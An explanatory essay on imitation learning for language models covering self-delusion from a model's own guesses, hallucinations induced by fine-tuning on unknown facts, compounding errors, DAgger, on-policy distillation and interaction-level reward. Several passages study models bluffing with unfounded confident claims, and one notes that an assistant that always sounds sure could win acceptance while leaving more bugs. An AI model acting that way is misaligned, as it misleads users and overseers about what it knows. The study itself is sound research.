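In a conversation, one unfounded statement can affect many later ones. Suppose the copy of the support agent guesses that a customer's password has expired, says so and sends a reset link. Assume that the agent misreads the screen 2% of the time, and that reset links fail for 10% of customers with expired passwords and for all customers suspected of fraud. The table gives the probability that the password really has expired, calculated both ways.

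| Point in the chat | Copy's statement treated as evidence | Copy's statement treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reply | 60% | 60% |
| After the copy says the password has expired | 99% | 60% |
| After the customer says the link failed | 88% | 13% |

In the first calculation, the password is still the likely explanation after the link fails, so the copy will probably tell the customer to try again. It gives its own guess as much weight as the agent's report deserves, because the agent wrote every such sentence in the training data.

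Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer case with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If an imitator counts its own plays as evidence, each play of a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other, by six (0.6/0.1). A payout then triples the odds and a loss divides them by three. Even a losing play doubles the odds, so losing on a machine never makes the imitator less likely to play it. In two of the three runs they show, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. An imitator that treated its plays as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of its runs.

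Language models can make the same error because everything they write becomes part of the history. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name an author have usually looked it up, so the model continues as if Maxwell's authorship were established.

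Experiments show that language models' earlier mistakes lead to new ones, although they don't isolate hidden knowledge as the cause. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that performance on a long task improved when the model could see only its most recent turns, and so fewer of its own errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier wrong answers can mislead models even on questions where they were initially confident. Reasoning before each answer may help a lot. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that, in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the effect of past errors didn't depend on size but disappeared when the models used their thinking mode.

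### Revealing what the expert knew

Self-delusion disappears when the observations reveal what the expert knew. If each box is labelled with its contents, both calculations give the same answer, because the choice adds no information beyond the label. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains. The support company can get the same benefit by including the contents of the second screen in the history, both in training and in use. It is hard, though, to notice everything the agent relied on, such as something a colleague told her.

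For knowledge that can't go into the history, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do and then acts on that prediction. The expert, who still knows where the prize is, reveals what she would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave her action. The game then continues from the model's action. Suppose the boxes stay in place for a second turn. If the model opened box 1 and found a frog, the expert now says box 2, and if it found the prize, she says box 1. Over many games the model learns to rely on what it found and ignore which box it chose. Ortega and colleagues prove that this training leads to a policy that treats past actions as interventions.

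The method needs an expert who can answer during training. Recordings can't replace her, even if they include every possible sequence of events. If the model opens box 1 in a game where the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Any other recording that starts with box 1 comes from a game with the prize in a different place.

Counterfactual teaching also doesn't change the first guess. The expert always names a box on the first turn, so the model keeps picking one at random and never learns to say that it doesn't know. The resulting policy is a form of Thompson sampling, which picks a guess about the hidden fact in proportion to its probability, acts as if the guess were right, and revises it after seeing the result. That works well for slot machines, where a bad guess wastes one play. A support assistant trained this way would still begin with an unfounded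 explanation, but would usually drop it after the link failed.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) similarly concludes that learners can match the expert's average performance in the long run if they act during training, the hidden facts gradually become clear, and early mistakes are reversible. Learners that only study recordings struggle to do so.

Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and the last five varied, but the experts always knew the whole code. When the model set the last five switches itself, it wrongly predicted success. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, with the failures labelled. The KL divergence between its predictions of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 nats, but its rate of opening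 the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model's predictions now accounted for its guessing, but the retraining used outcome labels, which pure behaviour cloning doesn't use.

### Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know

Annotators often write answers using facts they remember or have looked up. Fine-tuning on these answers then makes a language model give high probability to claims it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the common conjecture that this teaches models to make things up. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares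 of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done little harm. By 50 passes, it had learned them all and had become worse at questions it could answer before. When all the training facts were unknown, its accuracy on the facts it had originally known best fell from 96% at the early stopping point to 56% after 50 passes.

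Stopping training early and removing the unknown facts each avoided most of this damage. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know" in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. At the early stopping point, the model trained on the original answers got 43% of test questions right and 57% wrong. The model trained with the "I don't know" answers got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined to answer 41%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall with further training.

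This experiment measured whether the model lost knowledge, but the miscalibration argument is that the model will bluff about things it never knew. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) is more relevant to that claim. It found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses it was trained to give to unfamiliar examples. A model trained on confident responses to those examples makes confident claims, while one trained on admissions of ignorance is more likely to admit ignorance.

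Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with Qwen and Llama models. As a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from 93%. The usual explanation is that the model learns to give unfounded answers. To test whether this was the whole cause, they taught models which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that sounded like real cities, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the usual explanation were complete, both kinds should have reduced accuracy equally. With a million invented places, the city-like names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, and the codes by at most 4.

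Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations. When a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its answer for Milan also moves towards Greece. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern with invented biographies in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. Unknown facts did more damage to other tasks when the wording was similar, even if the meaning was different. The damage was also much worse when every example of one type of fact, such as people's universities, was unknown than when some were known.

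Interference explains the lost knowledge well, but the models may also have learned to bluff. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on facts the models had known, so their results would hardly reflect a habit of bluffing about unknown ones. They distinguish this forgetting from errors caused by gaps in what the model learned in pretraining.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide better evidence of bluffing. They split crowd-written answers to ordinary requests into separate claims and tested which ones the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall. They then made three training sets with the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the share of facts in the answers that the base model already knew differed between sets. After training, the model from each set wrote biographies of 500 people.

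| Known share of facts in training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Share of claims with support in Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models had trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. This is probably because refusals in its training data coincided with not knowing, while the other two datasets also contained many confident answers that the model couldn't have given from its own knowledge. The miscalibration argument predicts this result. The test covered one model and one dataset, and the answers with no known facts also contained fewer claims.

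Removing unknown claims from training answers made models more reliable but less informative. With this method, unsupported claims in the biographies fell from about 9,000 under ordinary fine-tuning to about 2,000, but supported claims also fell by half and refusals rose from 4 to 252. A milder filter from *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes claims to which the model assigns low probability. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, it raised the supported share from 36% to 45% and lost almost no supported claims. Training the model on its own unchecked answers didn't help, because they already contained errors.

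Other remedies protect existing knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for departing from an earlier version's predictions, which cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points while the model still learned the new facts. Training only the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the text, also preserved old knowledge but kept the model from learning new facts. Dang and colleagues put known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts. None of these three methods teaches a model to admit ignorance, so a company that wants that behaviour still needs demonstrations of it.

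### Correct answers with borrowed confidence

Demonstrations can teach misplaced confidence even when all of them are correct. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve mathematics problems with and without access to the solution. With the solution, its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and its use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 183 per answer to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on 800 correct answers, written either with the solution or without it, and tested it without solutions.

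| Training answers | Score on AIME 2024 | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution | 20.2% | 65.5% |

The model had learned to write like someone who already knew the answer, and it no longer did the checking it needed. The missing expressions of doubt seem to be part of the cause. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned four models on their own reasoning with such expressions suppressed, and all four did worse on AIME 2024, with one falling from 50% to 30%. But a model doesn't always need them. Kim and colleagues note that a related training method improved results in chemistry while making answers shorter, and suggest this was because the training and test questions came from the same six types.

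The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes several ways to make an informed teacher safer to copy. Developers can give the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of the solution, which leaves room for different lines of reasoning. They can also have the student ignore the teacher at tokens where the two models' predictions differ too much, since the teacher is probably using information there that the student lacks.

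### Causal confusion

A copy can also go wrong when it has all the information the demonstrator had. In causal confusion, which de Haan and colleagues described in 2019, the copy relies on a cue that accompanies the right one in the records. Pomerleau's network had the whole dirt road in view but steered mainly by the ditch. If the support agent apologises for serious problems, and customers with serious problems often type in capitals, a copy may learn to apologise whenever a customer types in capitals.

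*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) separates this case from one in which the learner lacks information, as when a driver hears car horns but the learner has only video. If the copy apologises in response to capitals, the company can add chats in which customers describe serious problems in ordinary type, and log loss will then favour the right cue. But more chats won't help a copy that needs the information on the second screen unless they include that information.

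## Errors that build up over a long interaction

A copy that has all the demonstrator's information will still make some mistakes. In a long interaction, each mistake becomes part of the history the copy has to continue from. If the demonstrator never made that mistake, the demonstrations contain no example of what to do next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the task's length. This became the standard theoretical argument against behaviour cloning for long tasks, but more recent work has considerably changed how the problem is understood.

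### One error in a hundred

If the copy of the support agent picks a different reply from hers in 1% of the situations in the records, its chance of getting through 100 turns without an error is 0.99^100, or 37%, so about 63% of 100-turn chats contain at least one error. If the copy always recovered at once, the average chat would have one bad turn. In the worst case, the first error leads to situations that the records don't cover, and every later turn is bad too.

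To get the general formula, write ε for the error rate and T for the number of steps. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε. An error at step 1 can spoil T steps, an error at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so on. The average cost is therefore at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than εT².

| Turns | Chats with at least one error | Average bad turns if the copy recovers at once | Average bad turns if the first error spoils the rest |
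|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0 | 37.2 |

In the last column, going from 10 turns to 20 nearly quadruples the cost. At 100 turns, εT² equals 100, the maximum possible cost for a chat of that length, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

The worst case occurs in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use has to rely on its own previous prediction. By the paper's formula, a 1% error rate in training becomes about 29 errors in a sequence of 100 items. The same holds for language models.

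The harm a mistake does depends on whether the conversation can recover from it. If the copy asks which device the customer is using when he has already said so, he repeats himself and the chat goes on. But if it tells him to delete his account and he does, nothing it does afterwards will help much.

### DAgger and recoverability

Pomerleau dealt with missing recoveries by altering his road images. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which goes back to the demonstrator:

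1. Train a copy on the demonstrator's records.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then keep the copy that performs best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the demonstrator's job as deciding whether she agrees with the copy's action and, if not, what it should have done. She can also take over some of the actions in early rounds, so that she doesn't spend time on situations that only a poor copy would reach. But Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which she stops acting after the first round, often works best. Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching also asks an expert about points the learner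 has reached, but it aims to stop the learner treating its own guesses as evidence, whereas the aim here is to cover the situations that the learner's mistakes create.

The benefit depends on how well the demonstrator can recover from the copy's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the copy handles a T-turn chat alone, and the demonstrator then takes over one turn earlier each time until she handles all of it. Each change affects the total cost only if the two would have acted differently at that turn, and then by at most u. Adding up the T changes gives a difference of at most uTε.

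With u = 2, an error rate of 1% and 100 turns, the copy does at most 2 units worse than the demonstrator, compared with 37 in the worst case above. The formula uses the copy's error rate in situations it reaches itself, which may be higher than its rate on the original records. DAgger trains on those situations. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the copies does worse than the demonstrator by at most about uTε plus a constant.

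If a mistake can do permanent damage, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than behaviour cloning's. DAgger can teach a copy to recover only from mistakes that the demonstrator could have recovered from.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games, and it outperformed earlier methods on both. The expert was a person in the racing game Super Tux Kart and, in Super Mario Bros., a planning program that can be queried any number of times.

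### Fitting whole conversations

The εT² calculation takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues studied how many demonstrations a copy needs and found that task length matters much less than the formula implies.

The log losses on tokens add up to the loss on a reply, and the losses on replies add up to the loss on the agent's whole side of the chat, given the customer's messages. Minimising log loss therefore fits the distribution of whole trajectories.

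Suppose an agent always gives the same reply in the same situation, and every policy the model could learn is also deterministic. If one of these policies departs from her replies at some point in 1% of chats, the chance that it matches her in every turn of 1,000 recorded chats is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, however long the chats are. With a million possible policies, about 1,700 recorded chats are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, every policy that departs from her replies in 1% of chats or more.

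A departure from the agent's behaviour can reduce the copy's total reward by at most R, the range of the total reward. Distribution shift adds no further loss. The copy and the agent face the same situations until the first departure, so the share of chats with a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. A copy that departs from the agent in 1% of chats therefore loses at most 1% of R on average.

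For a demonstrator who always acts the same way, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

demonstrator's expected reward − copy's expected reward ≤ 8R log(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and N is the number of policies the model can express. Suppose that a chat earns 1 if the customer gets back into his account and 0 otherwise, so that R = 1. With a million policies, 10,000 recorded chats and δ = 5%, the copy's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the agent's. T doesn't appear in the bound. A real neural network isn't a list of a million policies, but log N stands for how much the model has to learn.

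This is consistent with the older formula. If the copy departs from the agent in 1% of hundred-turn chats and makes one error each time, its error rate per turn is 0.01%. With a penalty of up to 1 per turn, εT² is then 1, which equals 1% of the maximum penalty of 100. The older argument left out the fact that a longer record also contains more examples, so the error rate per turn can fall as the chats get longer.

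The guarantee has conditions:

- The model can represent the demonstrator's policy.
- The total reward has a fixed range. If each turn can earn up to 1, R grows with T, and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Learning a separate rule for each step needs up to T times as many demonstrations.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
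- The copy's customers respond to a given message as the agent's customers would have done.

Since the whole history can count as the situation, the guarantee also covers interaction rewards.

### Demonstrators who vary

Most people don't always give the same reply. For a demonstrator whose behaviour varies, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound is, up to a constant,

√(σ² log(N/δ) / n).

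Here σ² measures how much her choices among replies affect the outcome. If she varies only her wording, σ² is close to zero and the bound is nearly as good as before. σ² is larger if she sometimes sends a reset link and sometimes transfers the customer, and one works much better than the other. Since σ² is never more than R², the interaction's length still doesn't matter when the total reward has a fixed range. But the copy improves more slowly, because halving this term takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

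The table shows how the number of demonstrations must grow with T to keep the total shortfall below a fixed level, for a model that uses the same parameters throughout.

| Demonstrator | One score for the whole interaction | A score at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts the same way | No growth | In proportion to T |
| Varies | No growth | Up to T² |

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that questions the demonstrator during training, including DAgger, can improve on these worst cases. Questioning the demonstrator can still help in particular tasks. In one of their constructions, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second action can correct any mistake in the first. Offline copying, which uses only recorded demonstrations, has to learn the complicated pattern, while a learner that can ask questions learns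 the correction instead.

They tested the theory by training neural networks to copy other networks of the same design, so that each copy could represent its demonstrator. One task was to make a simulated figure walk and another was to play the Atari game Beamrider, with lengths from 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average didn't depend on length. With this scaling, longer walks didn't widen the reward gap between copy and demonstrator, and the gap in Beamrider shrank slightly with length. In the walking task, log loss on held-out demonstrations predicted reward well, unlike in the InstructGPT experiments.

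The gap widened slightly in a driving task and clearly in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, so there was more to learn from the same number of demonstrations. A support chat may resemble the bracket task more than the walk, since a good reply at turn 50 can depend on something the customer said at turn 3.

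Representability is probably the condition least likely to hold in practice. If even the best policy the model can express departs from the demonstrator at some rate ε per step, a copy trained simply to make few errors can again fall short of the demonstrator by an amount that grows as εT². Log loss keeps its advantage only if the model can come close to the demonstrator's distribution over whole trajectories.

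### On-policy distillation

Despite this theory, developers of language models often get better results from on-policy distillation. The copy, or student, writes its own responses, and the demonstrator, or teacher, scores them by how probable it finds them. Training then usually minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from behaviour cloning:

Σ π(a | h) log [π(a | h) / D(a | h)].

The reversed divergence averages over the copy's replies, so it gives heavy weight to replies the demonstrator would rarely or never give. In the earlier example, the copy told 1% of customers to delete their accounts. If the human agent would say this once in a million chats, the usual divergence is 0.01 nats and the reversed one is about 0.08. But like log loss, the reversed divergence doesn't measure how harmful a reply is.

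Like DAgger, on-policy distillation queries the teacher about situations that the copy has reached. The teacher must be able to assign a probability to any text, so it can be a language model but not a person. Two papers from June 2026 try to explain why on-policy distillation often beats supervised fine-tuning, even though it has no general advantage in Foster and colleagues' theory.

### Demonstrators the model cannot represent

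Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, attribute online imitation's advantage to cases where the student can't represent the teacher. They first tested a teacher that the student could certainly represent. They improved a language model with reinforcement learning, then trained the original model to copy the improved one. The tasks were Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and two sets of mathematics problems. The models had between 1.5 and about 3 billion parameters.

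On all three tasks, fine-tuning on the improved model's responses matched that model's performance. On-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. The researchers also fine-tuned on demonstrations from sources they considered unrepresentable. They used ready-made solutions for Countdown and, for the school mathematics set GSM8K, responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. In both cases the student fell well short of its demonstrator.

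Learning from the larger model also did more damage to other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by more than 2 points, compared with at most half a point with the representable teacher. The student trained on ready-made Countdown solutions also did much worse on puzzles with larger numbers.

These results don't fully isolate the effect of representability. The representable teachers started as the same model as the student, so their responses were probably also close to what the student would have written. The comparison also left out on-policy distillation from the unrepresentable sources, so it shows where fine-tuning fails but not that distillation would have succeeded there.

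The theoretical part shows how fine-tuning can fail even when the interaction is a single response. Suppose that the support agent solves 99% of difficult cases by a method too complex for the model to learn, and 1% by a simple test that it could learn. Both methods always work. Only one record in a hundred is then useful to the model, so the model may need about 100 times as many records. Zhang and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this in general. A model that tries its own replies can get feedback on the simple test directly.

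Asking helps only if the teacher's scores are higher for the right policies among those the student can express. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which actions are points on a plane. An action earns a reward if its second coordinate isn't negative, and the teacher's actions scatter around (−2, 2). A student that must centre its actions where the first coordinate is 0 learns to centre them on (0, 2) and earns the reward 97.7% of the time. A student that must centre its actions where the two coordinates are equal learns to centre them on (0, 0) and earns it 50% of the time. The first student's limitation does no harm because it affects only the first coordinate, which has no effect on the reward.

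The choice of teacher also affected results in practice. Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The model's average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher, but only to 27.1% with the other.

### Noisy demonstrators

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the demonstrations are noisy. The demonstrator usually follows a good policy, but at each step she does something else with probability η. The copy has to match what she would achieve without this noise.

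In the hardest cases, one slip changes the rest of the interaction. A learner can then see how to handle the last turn of a clean chat only in records where the demonstrator made no earlier slips. If she has a 5% chance of slipping on each turn, only 0.6% of hundred-turn records are free of slips. Sriraman and colleagues prove that offline learning can require about (1 − η)^−(T+2) times as many demonstrations, where η is the noise rate and T is the length of the interaction, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works.

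| Noise per turn | Extra factor for 10 turns | Extra factor for 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 190 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 46,000 |
| 20% | 15 | 7.7 billion |

A learner that can question the noisy demonstrator avoids this growth. The learner takes the actions itself, so a slip by the demonstrator spoils one of her answers but doesn't change the next situation. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm, NAIL, for which the number of rounds grows with T² in general. A variant needs a number of rounds that doesn't depend on T if the demonstrator without noise would always act the same way in a given situation, and if her slips are spread over many different wrong actions and are not too frequent.

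The experiments used a simpler version, in which the student always writes its most probable next token and the teacher scores the result. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student samples its tokens at random, which adds noise. One task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The teacher was nearly perfect until the researchers corrupted it. Each token had a 20% chance of being random, and once one was, all later tokens were too.

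Without noise, most methods learned the addition task, and supervised fine-tuning learned it fastest. With noise, NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the teacher. The noise was extreme, since only about one record in a thousand would stay uncorrupted past 31 tokens.

On GSM8K, the teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student 270 million. The teacher solved 60% of the problems at normal temperature (the clean version) and none at a temperature of 4 (the noisy version). All the online methods clearly beat fine-tuning when the teacher was clean. With the noisy teacher, one of the two versions of NAIL learned something and every other method stayed at zero. In testing, all the students chose the most probable token each time. This removed scattered errors in the chess experiments,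 but fine-tuning on the noisy teacher still scored zero here.

### Comparing the two explanations

Both papers accept Foster and colleagues' result for a demonstrator who is clean and representable, and each looks for a condition that fails in practice. They disagree about whether on-policy distillation helps when teacher and student have the same design. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit, but Sriraman and colleagues say that developers do see one, and conclude that representability can't be the whole explanation.

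The two papers conflict partly because they measure success differently. Suppose the support agent solves 80% of cases but would solve 95% if she never slipped. Zhang and colleagues would compare the model with her actual performance, so the target would be 80% and her slips would be part of the behaviour to copy. Sriraman and colleagues would set the target at 95%. Fine-tuning on the same data can therefore meet the first target and miss the second.

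The explanations also differ on how the length of an interaction affects errors. A demonstrator that the student cannot represent should cause errors even in a single reply, while noise should matter little in short chats but could cause severe errors in long ones. The GSM8K experiment with a clean teacher fits Zhang and colleagues' account well, because the student was about a quarter of the teacher's size. The addition experiment supports the noise account, but it used far more noise than a competent teacher would produce. A better test would use a teacher and student of the same design and vary noise and length separately.

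### What this means for human demonstrators

Human demonstrators have both problems. An experienced support agent may diagnose a fault in a way that a small model can't reproduce, and she also sometimes makes mistakes. In a ten-turn chat, mistakes in 5% of turns would less than double the number of records needed, even in the worst case. Ordinary support chats are therefore probably short enough for noise to be a minor problem, but an assistant that works through hundreds of steps is much more vulnerable to it.

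A person also can't answer questions at the rate these methods require. If the copy handles 1,000 practice chats with 20 replies each, one round of DAgger requires 20,000 judgments from the agent. At a minute each, that takes about 330 hours, and the method needs several rounds. A company could use a language model as the teacher, but it would then be copying that model rather than the agent.

Recorded demonstrations can cover some mistakes without any questions to the demonstrator, if they show her recovering. Sriraman and colleagues mention DART, a 2017 method that deliberately disturbs the demonstrator's actions during recording so that she has to recover. Her slips may therefore be useful if she corrects them, but the copy learns to repeat any that she leaves uncorrected.

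Dang, Just and Jia (2026) provide some evidence in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* that copying can teach a model to recover from errors. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on another model's records of completing command-line tasks, and varied how much of each record they kept. They then gave the trained model eight attempts at each test task.

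| Tokens kept per record | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| About 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| About 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| About 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 26 |

Later parts of the records contain more failed commands and corrections, and training on them was associated with more recoveries. The gains stopped at about 12,000 tokens. Training first on short records, and then only on the longer continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability, raised the number of successful attempts at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. This fits the view that demonstrations work best when they are close to what the model can already do.

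Another compromise is to ask the demonstrator only about failures. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), the student is a small model that carries out tasks on websites, and the teacher is a larger model that reveals only its text, not its probabilities. The teacher reads each failed attempt, finds the first mistake and rewrites the student's reasoning and actions from there on. It writes in the student's style because the student assigns very low probability to the teacher's usual wording. Students trained this way scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than those trained by behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning or other kinds of teacher editing.

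A support supervisor could correct failed chats in much the same way, and would have far fewer replies to read than with DAgger. But someone first has to decide which chats failed, and that requires information about outcomes.

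## Reward that depends on how an interaction unfolds

It is often impossible to tell from a single reply whether a support chat failed. A password-reset link is a good reply to a customer whose password has expired, but a bad one if he wrote two messages earlier that he had already tried it. Chen and colleagues therefore define reward over the whole interaction. The reward at each turn is a function r(x, b, a; h) of the current context x, the person's action b, the AI system's action a and the history h. The interaction reward is the sum over all turns, and the goal is to find the policy that maximises

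average over trajectories of Σ r(x, b, a; h).

The trajectories in this average are those that the AI system produces when it works with the person. Chen and colleagues contrast this goal with behaviour cloning, which maximises

log π(human output | input).

This formula does not contain r, and the person's only role in it is to produce the output to copy. In the goal above, the person is a partner whose actions affect the score.

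Chen and colleagues' main example is a developer who uses an AI coding assistant. At first she accepts its suggestions to save time. After some turn out to be wrong, she checks everything and wants explanations, and once the assistant has been right for a while she checks less again. Ten lines of unexplained code may therefore help her one day and annoy her another. Counting the suggestions she accepts is also a poor way to measure how much the assistant helps, since one that always sounds sure could get more suggestions accepted and leave her with more bugs. Chen and colleagues care about whether the two together produce correct, maintainable code while the developer keeps appropriate oversight. The assistant can contribute to this by admitting uncertainty or asking a question, even if she would have preferred an immediate answer.

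### Testing the argument against copying

The value of a turn depends on other turns, but likelihood measures agreement with the demonstrator and has no term for what happens next. The policy with the highest likelihood therefore need not have the highest interaction reward.

In most conversations, the value of a turn depends partly on what follows. Asking a customer which device he uses, for example, helps only if the assistant makes good use of the answer. Early misunderstandings may also affect later turns. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Users signalled a misunderstanding at the first turn in 12% of conversations, and when they did, the chance of another at the next turn was 30%. Difficult requests would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't prove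 that one failure causes the next.

A score for a single reply can take account of later turns. For example, a developer could score each reply by the average total reward of the chats that continue from it, which reinforcement learning researchers call an action value. Log loss doesn't measure this reward, because it depends only on the probability the model assigned to the demonstrator's reply.

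A cloned model can respond to earlier messages in a chat only if its input includes them. Chen and colleagues' formula has a single input, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise writes the fine-tuning objective in terms of a prompt and a response. That input could be just the customer's latest message, but a developer can use the full history instead, and minimising log loss then fits the distribution of whole chats. Chen and colleagues object that cloning doesn't capture how history shapes the outcome. A model trained on full histories does respond to the history, but its training includes no information about which outcomes were good.

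Consequences can also influence the copy because the demonstrator takes them into account. The support agent asks about the device because the answer will help her choose the right instructions. A copy that learns to ask at the same points gets the benefit, even though its questions are never scored. *What Broke & Why* describes the limit of imitation as the difference between what people can demonstrate and what they can only judge. A skilled agent can demonstrate a good sense of when to ask, even if she couldn't explain it. The argument therefore shows that copying doesn't guarantee high interaction reward, but it leaves open how much reward a copy of a good demonstrator would get.

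### How much a close copy earns

A copy that produces nearly the same trajectories as its demonstrator must earn nearly the same reward. Let P(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ when the demonstrator acts, and Q(τ) its probability when the copy acts. The total variation distance between them, δ, is the sum of P(τ) − Q(τ) over all trajectories that are more probable under the demonstrator. If every trajectory earns a reward r(τ) between 0 and R, then

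demonstrator's expected reward − copy's expected reward = Σ (P(τ) − Q(τ)) r(τ) ≤ Rδ.

The trajectories that are more probable under the demonstrator have a total excess probability of δ, so they contribute at most Rδ. The others contribute zero or less. Swapping the two policies gives the same limit in the other direction.

Suppose a chat earns 1 if it solves the customer's problem and 0 otherwise, and the agent succeeds in 90% of chats. If δ is 0.05, the copy succeeds in 85% to 95% of chats. The calculation doesn't use the form of the reward, so it also applies when the reward depends on the order of the turns, the customer's mood at the end, or a remark at turn 3 that mattered at turn 20, even if nobody has written that reward down. For example, if the agent explains refusals in a way that keeps customers calm, a close copy will keep them about as calm.

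A log loss that looks almost perfect at each reply can still allow a large difference over a whole chat. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, δ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two distributions over trajectories, and that divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each reply. With 20 replies per chat and a divergence of 0.001 nats at each, the total is 0.02 and δ is at most 0.1. The model that gave the agent's three replies probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% had a divergence of 0.027 nats. If it did equally well at all 20 replies, the bound on δ would be 0.52, which guarantees very little, although the actual difference may be much smaller.

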